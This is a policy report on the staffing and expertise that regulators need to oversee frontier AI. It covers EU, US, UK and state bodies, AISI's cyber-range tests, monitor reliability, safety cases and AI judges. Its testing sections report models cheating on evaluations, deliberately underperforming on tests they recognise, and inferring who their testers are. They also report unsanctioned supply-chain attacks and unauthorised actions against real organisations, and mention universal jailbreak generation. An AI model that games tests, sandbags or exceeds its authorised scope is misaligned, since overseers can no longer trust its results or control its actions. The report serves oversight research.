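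The Commission answers that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports a related argument that the breaches could show the companies had failed to assess the risks of their own internal research.

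The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers not to assume that they are exempt from the Act. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory. Neither company planned for its model to get out, so even the hacking of a real company does not appear to meet that definition.

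The Commission's position is strongest when the model being tested is already on sale in Europe, because its developer then clearly has duties under Article 55. It is weakest when the developer has never released the model and might never do so. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the AI Office might have to wait for a release before it could demand access. But a model can escape much earlier, just as the Montara well blew out before the platform produced any oil.

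### The United States

The American government reviews models before release, but no law specifies what it should look for. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

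Export controls can stop a release faster than a fine can. But they exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so they do not set a safety goal that a developer could show it has met. Outsiders also cannot judge how well officials made the decision. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not explain how the framework worked. If officials approved a model for bad reasons, the public might not learn of it without an inquiry like Borthwick's.

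The US government's main source of expertise on frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a developer to do anything. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. That is less than a fifth of the EU AI Office's budget.

After the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow a dangerous model, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). The department would still need someone who could tell when a model was dangerous enough to shut down.

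### What California and New York ask officials to judge

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so officials mainly have to judge whether a company has followed its own framework.

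Even that can take technical knowledge. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk but released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

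To settle the dispute, the attorney general's staff would have to decide what the framework meant and then perhaps how independently the model could work. Lawyers are well equipped for the first but would need expert help with the second. The law also gives a company a reason to write vague commitments, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts.

The incident rules leave gaps too. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) after the German wiki affair that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Under SB 53, for example, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which somebody has to judge.

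New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets up a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined $3 million for repeated violations. The office could gradually build expertise that an attorney general's staff, who handle every kind of case, might not. But neither law lets officials demand access to a model and test it, as the EU can.

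### Britain's institute without powers

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to Transformer, it started with £100 million and had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It hired faster than the EU's AI Office partly because it could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also credits its freedom from much of the government's usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

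The institute tests new models and publishes some of its findings, but it is not a regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain set it up to monitor risks while declining to regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so when the paper was written. The paper proposes a flexible regulator with broad principles for the most advanced developers, which would amount to goal-setting.

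A developer can ignore the institute's findings if it disagrees with them, and can withhold its next model if it dislikes the questions. The institute may therefore be reluctant to criticise a company it depends on for access. But developers may disclose more to testers who cannot fine them, much as airline crews do under America's lenient reporting scheme.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Legal power | Technical staff | Budget | Own testing capacity | Date of figures |
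|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | Most of the 36 to just over 40 people in its safety unit | €46.5 million | Small team, plus outside experts | Staff 2026; budget 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own | Not available | Up to $10 million, for its predecessor | Tests models by agreement | 2024 |
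| California's attorney general and emergency services office | Can seek fines and receive incident reports | Not available | Not available | None under SB 53 | 2026 |
| New York's new office | Will receive incident reports; the state can seek fines | Not available | Not available | None under the RAISE Act | Law takes effect 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | About 90 of 250 | £100 million at the start | Tests models by agreement | Staff 2025; budget 2023 |

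The EU's safety unit has a little over one person for each of the 30 or so developers that received the first requests. Norway's offshore regulator had 161 employees in 2010 and now oversees 109 fixed and mobile facilities and onshore plants, which works out to about 1.5 employees for each. Many of those facilities share an owner, and if 30 companies owned them all, for example, the regulator would have more than five employees per company.

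The comparison is rough. Norway's figure includes administrative staff, while the EU's leaves out the lawyers and others in the rest of the AI Office. Only some of the 30 developers make models with systemic risk, and if ten do, the unit has about four people for each. AI Office staff can also run the same test on several models without the travel that offshore inspections require. But a Norwegian inspector can get to know a platform over decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months.

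## What independent tests of AI models have shown

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a developer's answers can have someone else test the model. By late 2026, outside testers could prove that a model had a dangerous ability, at least in cybersecurity. But most outcome-based duties require the developer to keep a risk low, which is much harder to show by testing.

### How a test can give false reassurance

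When the law requires a developer to limit the risk that criminals will use its model to break into companies, a tester has to decide which break-ins matter. Stealing emails from a dentist's office and shutting down a power station are both cyberattacks, and a model that can't do the second may be good at the first. If the tester tested only the attack on the power station, the developer could truthfully say that its model had been unable to carry out a cyberattack in testing.

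The tester also needs a task that stands in for the harm, because nobody can let a model attack a real company. In cybersecurity this is often a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. A model can get stuck partway through the range even if it could have found another way into a real network.

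A model may also reach the goal in a way the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to check what the model did as well as its score, and the record of one attempt can be very long.

The model that is tested may not be the one that customers get. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release, and later received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved at a different point in training. AISI found that the newer copy was better at cyberattacks. It completed a cyberattack test called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone could be luck, since two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But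 the newer copy also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. A regulator that had approved the model based on the first test would have approved a weaker model than the one Anthropic went on to build.

Getting a model to show everything it can do takes skill, and testers call this elicitation. A model with too little computing time or poor tools looks less capable than it is. AISI found that raising the usual limit on computing changed both the ability it measured and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that its tests may slightly understate what freely downloadable models can do, because it had not tuned the tests for them. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on a set of puzzle games with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, according to Research & Development World. The adapter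 works only with OpenAI's models, and a tester without it would probably have found Astra less capable.

Unlike a valve under inspection, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. Models may also be able to work out quite a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent sealed inside the institute's test system had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research there.

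Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each try, it will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the tester may then record that the model cannot break in. A criminal who lets it try 100 times will almost certainly get in.

Even a well-run test needs interpreting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed five of the figures in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra within hours. One was the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up. OpenAI cut the new model's rate from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The old model's rate went from about three times the new model's to almost five times. OpenAI said the new figures were its best estimate of how the available model performed, which may well be right, but an outsider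 who has only the figures can't check.

Independent test results sometimes seem to conflict with the developer's. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model can become more careful in most situations but less careful in one. A regulator would have to compare the two sets of test conditions to decide which mattered more for the duty it was enforcing.

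### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest cyber range so far, called Zero Energy, took five months to build. The American security company SpecterOps helped with it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The company keeps its office, management and research systems separate, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs attack-detection software on its machines. The testers did not deliberately add a way to break in.

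The model starts without a login, on a computer that can reach the network. It must gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did this in every completed run, without human help. The figures below come from Zorz and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

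| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

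GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it is safe, because better tools or a larger budget might have changed the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, it would have recorded at most six successes, and the model would have looked much less dangerous.

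AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. To judge whether OpenAI had reduced the risk, a regulator would need another test with the safeguards on, run by people trying hard to get round them. AISI also does this kind of work, and in February 2026 it described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests.

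No human or AI defenders were watching the network. A real company's security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. On the other hand, a real company has old systems that nobody has removed and employees who click on bad links. A skilled human attacker working with the model might also do better than the model alone. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a particular company.

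AISI also misconfigured a router when it set up the range, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. The test is good evidence that the models can defeat hardened internal systems, but weaker evidence that they could have reached those systems from the internet. The comparison between models is probably still valid, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed anyway. But a developer appealing an order based on this test would cite the router error.

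According to Constantin, AISI spent four days in mid-November testing an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, before OpenAI launched the model later that month. A public body can therefore test the most capable models in time to inform a decision about release, although AISI cannot make that decision itself. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the model's cyber ability. It would have been harder to resolve a case in which OpenAI rated the model as harmless and AISI could not get it to succeed at the test tasks.

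The range has now lost much of its value for comparing the best models, because two of them have perfect scores. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last a lot longer. AISI can still use the range to compare the models' speed and cost, but it will probably need a harder range to find out what the next model can do that these cannot.

Other tests suggest a less abrupt change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the company's easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. These figures show a large improvement that still leaves many tasks out of reach, whereas an official who saw only Zero Energy might conclude that models had gone from harmless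 to unstoppable in one generation. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so how difficult a task is for people is evidently not a reliable guide to how difficult it is for a model. This complicates any rule that sets a pass mark by level of difficulty.

### Whether anyone can watch a model in use

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to rely on safeguards. One of the main safeguards is a monitor, often a second AI model, that reviews the first model's actions and blocks harmful ones. Testing the monitor is then as important as testing the model.

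AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews. AISI then tracked those properties in its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

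A regulator's evidence about a monitor therefore goes out of date. The monitor may miss the next model even if it caught last year's, whereas a firewall that held on last year's platform will probably hold on an identical one. The developer would have to retest the monitor with each model, and somebody outside the company would have to judge whether the new test was hard enough.

### What developers let outsiders see

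In 2024, many outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, so they found only the problems that those questions brought out. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access. With the model's weights, an auditor can search automatically for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour, retrain the model briefly to expose hidden abilities, and examine its internal state. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the developer had trained the model and the results of the developer's own tests.

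Mehta's proposal for counting hours of testing gives rough values to different kinds of access. An hour with full access to the model's weights counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain the model as 0.7, and an hour of ordinary queries as 0.2. On that scale, 500 hours of queries are worth 100 hours with the weights. Mehta calls the numbers placeholders. The scale also assumes that enough hours of queries can make up for not having the weights, which is wrong if queries can't reveal a hidden behaviour at all.

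Independent testers have gained better access to AI models since 2024, mostly by agreement with the companies. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards before the public had access to the model. AISI has also tried to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, saw GPT-5's reasoning text when it evaluated the model in August 2025, and OpenAI answered its questions about training. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before METR could publish it. A year later, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The best evidence about the breach was in OpenAI's own logs.

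Mehta writes that outside evaluators, including national institutes, still often get less access than a developer's own testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators say they had far less time than before to study models ahead of release. Rising computing costs add to the pressure. A single range test can be cheap, with AISI estimating about $85 for 100 million tokens on one of Anthropic's older models, according to The Decoder. But testers have to repeat each test many times, on many tasks and for each new version, and the limit on computing has to rise as models become able to use more.

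Developers have a fair reason to be careful about access, because a model's weights could be stolen from a tester, and a model without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands. In 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, traced part of it to an attempted supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and tightened its security. A regulator that uses its legal powers to demand a model will have to be at least as good at containing it.

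### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also depend on people inside the company to tell them what to look for. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

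Outsiders can't settle which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Companies need rules on confidential information, and well-meaning employees can break them. But the dispute is a problem for independent testing even if OpenAI is right, because it means the company and its staff disagreed about what they could tell an evaluator. If the researchers are right, people can lose their jobs for helping one. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Other employees may well become more guarded with outside testers, even if OpenAI never intended that.

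A law could reduce the problem by stating what testers are entitled to know, so that employees have a legal duty to answer their questions rather than having to judge for themselves what to share. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, but Britain's institute and private evaluators such as METR work largely by agreement.

### Safety cases for AI

Someone still has to argue from test results that a model is safe enough to use. Such an argument is called a safety case, and AISI has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. In November of that year it published a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks, which is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to carry them out and do serious harm. This is the easiest kind of AI safety case to check, since it depends mainly on whether the tests were hard enough and whether the testers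 got the model to do its best.

Zero Energy largely rules out the argument that OpenAI's best models are unable to attack a well-defended network. OpenAI now has to argue that safeguards will stop misuse, that monitors will catch what the safeguards miss, and that the models will not act harmfully on their own. AISI published an example of a case based on safeguards in May 2025. A reviewer of such a case has to judge how several imperfect defences work together, much as an offshore inspector has to judge detectors, shutdown valves and firewalls. Offshore engineers have decades of records on how often valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for the defences around a model that is a few weeks old.

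OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews cover a period that product laws may miss but in which models can already cause harm, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. Safety cases are also more specific than a company-wide safety framework.

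Outsiders can learn from the announcement that the procedure exists and roughly when it applies. To judge whether it works, they would need the safety cases, the test records behind them and some idea of how often a review has stopped a model. The company also decides whether to accept its own safety case. In the British North Sea, the HSE makes that decision, but many platforms with accepted cases still deteriorated. The AI Office could use its powers to ask for a safety case, but it would need people who could tell a good one from a bad one.

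### How well experts and models judge safety research

No published experiment has tested whether reviewers can recognise a flawed AI safety case. The nearest substitute is a test of whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. To get clear cases, they kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researchers felt confident. A model then had to pick the better proposal in each of the remaining 92 pairs.

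The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. Another human researcher would have done so an estimated 77% of the time, and a coin toss would have done so 50% of the time. The test used only about 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Fable 5 may therefore be little better than chance or not far behind the researchers.

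Newer models did not do better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. She reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that they scored near chance or below it. GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardest network every time, but it did no better than chance at picking the proposal that experts preferred. A regulator should not assume that a model that excels at tasks with a clear answer will also be good at judging arguments without one.

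Before discussion, the human researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among those who felt strongly confident, and it reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues also dropped the closer pairs. Some of the early disagreement had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, but some was about whether a technique would work. If a regulator asks one expert to review a safety case, the answer may depend a good deal on which expert it asks. Having two experts discuss the case before deciding seems an easy improvement.

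The test also has limits as a guide to regulation. A model wrote the proposals, and the experts' preference counted as the correct answer because nobody carried out the research to see which would succeed. Choosing the more promising of two ideas is different from finding the flaw in one argument. A model might be poor at the first and better at the second, for example if the flaw is a number that doesn't match the test records.

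### AI systems as compliance judges

A regulator short of staff might use an AI model to read what companies send in. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested this on 168 invented promotions for crypto investments. An openly available model from OpenAI judged whether each promotion met one of two British financial rules. One requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading. The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.

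On ordinary texts, the model was right 96% of the time about the first rule and 74% about the second. Sarkar then took promotions that broke the rules and added reassuring phrases, such as a statement that the client could afford to lose everything, without fixing what was wrong. Under the Consumer Duty, accuracy fell to 27%, which means the model caught slightly fewer bad promotions than the weaker reviewers in the earlier safety-case illustration. Under the other rule, accuracy was still 92%.

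The experiment used only 28 texts with inserted phrases across both rules, so 27% probably means about four right answers out of 15. Sarkar alone decided what the right answers were, and the judge is far from the best model available in late 2026. A stronger model might not be misled by a stock phrase, but companies can also use stronger models to write the documents.

Companies can also practise on their own copy of an AI judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an unsound document 10% of the time, and each rewrite has an independent chance of passing. A company that tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.9^20), and it then submits only that one. This is harder to do to a human official, who would notice being sent 20 drafts and can ask questions that the document does not answer.

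Running two different models helps a little. Sarkar tried a second AI judge from another company, and the two agreed barely more often than chance on the altered Consumer Duty texts. A regulator could treat such disagreement as a warning and pass the document to a person, but it would then need the experts it had hoped to do without.

Sarkar also tried a cheaper arrangement in which a simple keyword check decided the clear cases and sent only the doubtful ones to the AI judge. Under the first rule, this arrangement got every altered text wrong. The inserted phrases made the keyword check classify those texts as clear, so it never passed them on, although the AI judge would have got most of them right. A regulator could make the same mistake by having an AI model sort safety cases and send experts only the ones it rates as doubtful. A company that had learned to satisfy the model would then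 avoid expert review. Sending experts a random sample of the cases the model rated as clear would catch some of that company's cases and show how often the model was wrong.

AI is more useful to a regulator when a person can check its answer quickly. A model can list every test that a safety case mentions and flag those with no results attached, and an official can confirm this by looking at the safety case. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a test and check their reading against the original record. This saves experts time, because nobody can read tens of millions of tokens for every run, but they must still decide what the record means.

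## What staff and testing capacity outcome-based AI rules would need

Under an outcome-based AI law, a regulator needs enough experts to do at least six jobs, though contractors can help with part of each.

| Job | Skills | Access and equipment | What to buy in | What to keep in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and challenge a safety case | Experience of building or testing frontier models; statistics | The case, the test records behind it and the right to question engineers | Opinions on special subjects such as virology | The questions and the decision |
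| Run or commission tests | Elicitation, cybersecurity, biology | The model with and without safeguards, its reasoning and weights, and secure computers | Building simulated networks and running trials | Choosing the tests and interpreting the records |
| Verify on site | Security engineering, interviewing | The developer's logs, data centres and staff | Attempts to break into the developer's systems | Choosing where and when to look |
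| Investigate incidents | Computer forensics | Logs and a copy of the model as it was that day | Forensic firms | The lead investigator |
| Reject a weak standard | Knowledge of how tests fail | Drafts and the evidence behind them | Academic reviewers | Someone able and willing to refuse |
| Defend a decision in court | Law, and the ability to explain a test to a judge | A full record of how officials decided | Barristers and expert witnesses | The official who made the decision |

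A contractor usually answers only the question the client asks. At Montara, the manufacturer of the metal caps could have told the department that they were not a barrier against a blowout, but no official thought to ask.

Some of the most useful questions an official can ask are about choices that a safety case may not mention. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An official with little expertise could then see that one developer gave its model ten attempts at a task and another gave its model a hundred, but judging whether a hundred was enough would take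 much more expertise.

On-site verification matters because the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to check than a test result. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. The total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^25 calculations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. An official with the chip invoices, usage logs and electricity bills can check that figure. To verify a test result, someone has to examine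 the original records or run the test again.

The outside help the EU already buys amounts to fewer people than it might seem. If each of the scientific panel's 60 members gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 120 weeks of work, the equivalent of three full-time reviewers. If a specialist costs €300,000 a year, the AI Office's €9 million of outside contracts would pay for ten specialists for three years.

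### How many people the work takes

Suppose twelve developers each make three major releases a year, and each release takes 30 person-weeks to review: five weeks of testing for each of the four dangers in the Code of Practice, four weeks to read the safety case, three to question the developer and three to write the decision. The 36 reviews would take 1,080 person-weeks. If each person works 40 weeks a year, the regulator needs 27 reviewers. It needs six more people to carry out 20 incident investigations a year at 12 person-weeks each.

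The total of 33 is slightly below the 38 people Tech Policy Press counted in the AI Office's safety team in July 2026, but the 33 covers only reviews and investigations. The table below adds the rest of the work, again with invented but plausible numbers.

| Work | Assumption | People | People if releases double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing releases | 30 person-weeks each | 27 | 54 |
| Investigating incidents | 20 a year, 12 person-weeks each | 6 | 6 |
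| Visiting developers | 4 visits a year to each, 5 person-weeks per visit | 6 | 6 |
| Building and updating tests | 4 people for each of four dangers | 16 | 16 |
| Reviewing standards | 2 full-time experts | 2 | 2 |
| Legal work | 6 lawyers | 6 | 6 |
| Secure computing | 6 engineers | 6 | 6 |
| Managers and office staff | 1 for every 5 others | 14 | 19 |
| Total | | 83 | 115 |
| Posts, if 15% are vacant | | 98 | 136 |

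A regulator would also want to review updates, since a newer version of a model can be more dangerous than the one it tested. Reviewing two updates after each major release, at five person-weeks each, would take nine more people. Having a second person read every safety case and discuss it with the first reader would add four weeks to each review, or about four more people in all. This seems worthwhile, given how often safety researchers disagreed before they talked to each other.

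Staffing for the average workload also leaves too few reviewers in busy months. If six developers release models in the same four weeks, the reviews take 180 person-weeks, and 27 reviewers can supply only 108 even if nobody is on holiday. The regulator then has to delay some releases, let them go ahead without a full review, or employ extra reviewers who will be less busy for the rest of the year.

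The regulator would need fewer staff if it reviewed some developers less thoroughly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If the regulator fully reviewed four developers and spent ten person-weeks on each of the other eight, it would need 15 reviewers instead of 27. Targeting worked well for pollution inspectors in Gujarat, who had some idea which factories were dirtiest. It would work less well for AI if a developer outside the top four made a sudden advance.

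### What campaigners and officials have proposed

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase its staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an item on a Czech website. The item compares this figure with the 36 officials who were enforcing the rules in August 2026, so the 160 appears to mean the enforcement team and not the whole AI Office, which already had 145 staff. AI Founders expects officials to rely on complaints for now, but to be able to check companies systematically once the team reaches even 80.

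A staff of 160 is more than the 136 posts in the table, but not excessive if developers release models more often or more companies reach the frontier. Reaching it would be hard, because growing from 36 to 160 in four years means adding 31 people a year. If 15% of the staff left each year, the team would also have to replace about 15 people annually. It would then need to hire about 46 people a year, more than the whole team in August 2026.

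The official plans are smaller. The Commission wants 38 more employees for the AI Office, but they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, Tech Policy Press reports. If all of them joined the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, enough for the 98 posts in the table but not for the 136. Some will have other work, however, because the AI Act covers much more than frontier models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had reported a plan to hire 53 people, partly to run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The two plans may overlap.

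Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, called for over 200 people to implement the rules when the EU's AI Office had about 85 staff, only around 30 of them working on implementation. In May 2026, he and four members from other political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not appear to match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

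The European Commission says it has established the "structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the technical know-how was still being built. Both could be true, since an office can have a testing team and a procedure for using it before the team has much experience.

Headcounts also leave out the quality of the staff, which seems to have mattered more than their number at Montara. A regulator with 60 weak reviewers may be less effective than one with 20 good ones. Budget documents list the number of posts because it is easy to count, but a government would learn more about how capable its reviewers are from the planted-flaw test described earlier.

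### Pay and levies

Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million a year. Paying 27 reviewers that much would cost $27 million a year, about half the AI Office's budget as Transformer reported it in 2025. A general pay rise like the one British offshore inspectors got in 1990 would barely narrow the pay gap.

A special pay scale for a few posts is more realistic. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million, although they would probably earn more than the commissioner they worked for. Giving a regulator the freedom to hire quickly costs less than raising salaries, and Britain's institute shows that a government can recruit well without matching company pay. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific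 talent, not familiar faces*. More than 100 days into its own setup, the AI Office had not yet appointed a head for its safety unit.

The regulator would also need steady funding. After Macondo, the National Commission recommended that the offshore industry pay for its regulators through fees attached to its leases, so that their budgets would be adequate and stable. AI developers don't lease anything from the state, but a law could charge them directly. At €200,000 a post, including offices and computers, the 98 posts would cost about €20 million a year. Ten companies with a turnover of €20 billion each could cover that if each paid 0.01% of its turnover.

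The EU has a precedent in its Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission charge very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A cap based on net income would suit AI poorly, because a developer with large sales can still make a loss and would then pay nothing.

The Northern Territory collected more than twice as much in offshore fees as it budgeted for regulation, so a law that creates an AI levy should reserve the money for the regulator. Charging a fee for each approved release would be a mistake, because the regulator would lose income whenever it refused one. A charge on turnover would avoid this problem, though companies that pay for a regulator may still expect a say in how quickly it works.

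### Borrowed staff and resident inspectors

Developers employ many of the people who know how frontier models fail, so a regulator might borrow some on secondment. An engineer seconded for a year would bring up-to-date knowledge but would then return to a company that benefits from lenient regulation. Keeping the engineer away from the employer's own models would not remove the conflict of interest, because the other developers are the employer's competitors. An engineer who helped build the regulator's tests could also bring knowledge of the test questions back to the employer.

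The Commission has to consider outside evaluators' recent contracts with AI providers, and it would be odd to apply a looser rule to staff on loan. Universities and government laboratories are safer sources of such staff, especially for biology and security, although their people may have less experience of getting the most out of a new model.

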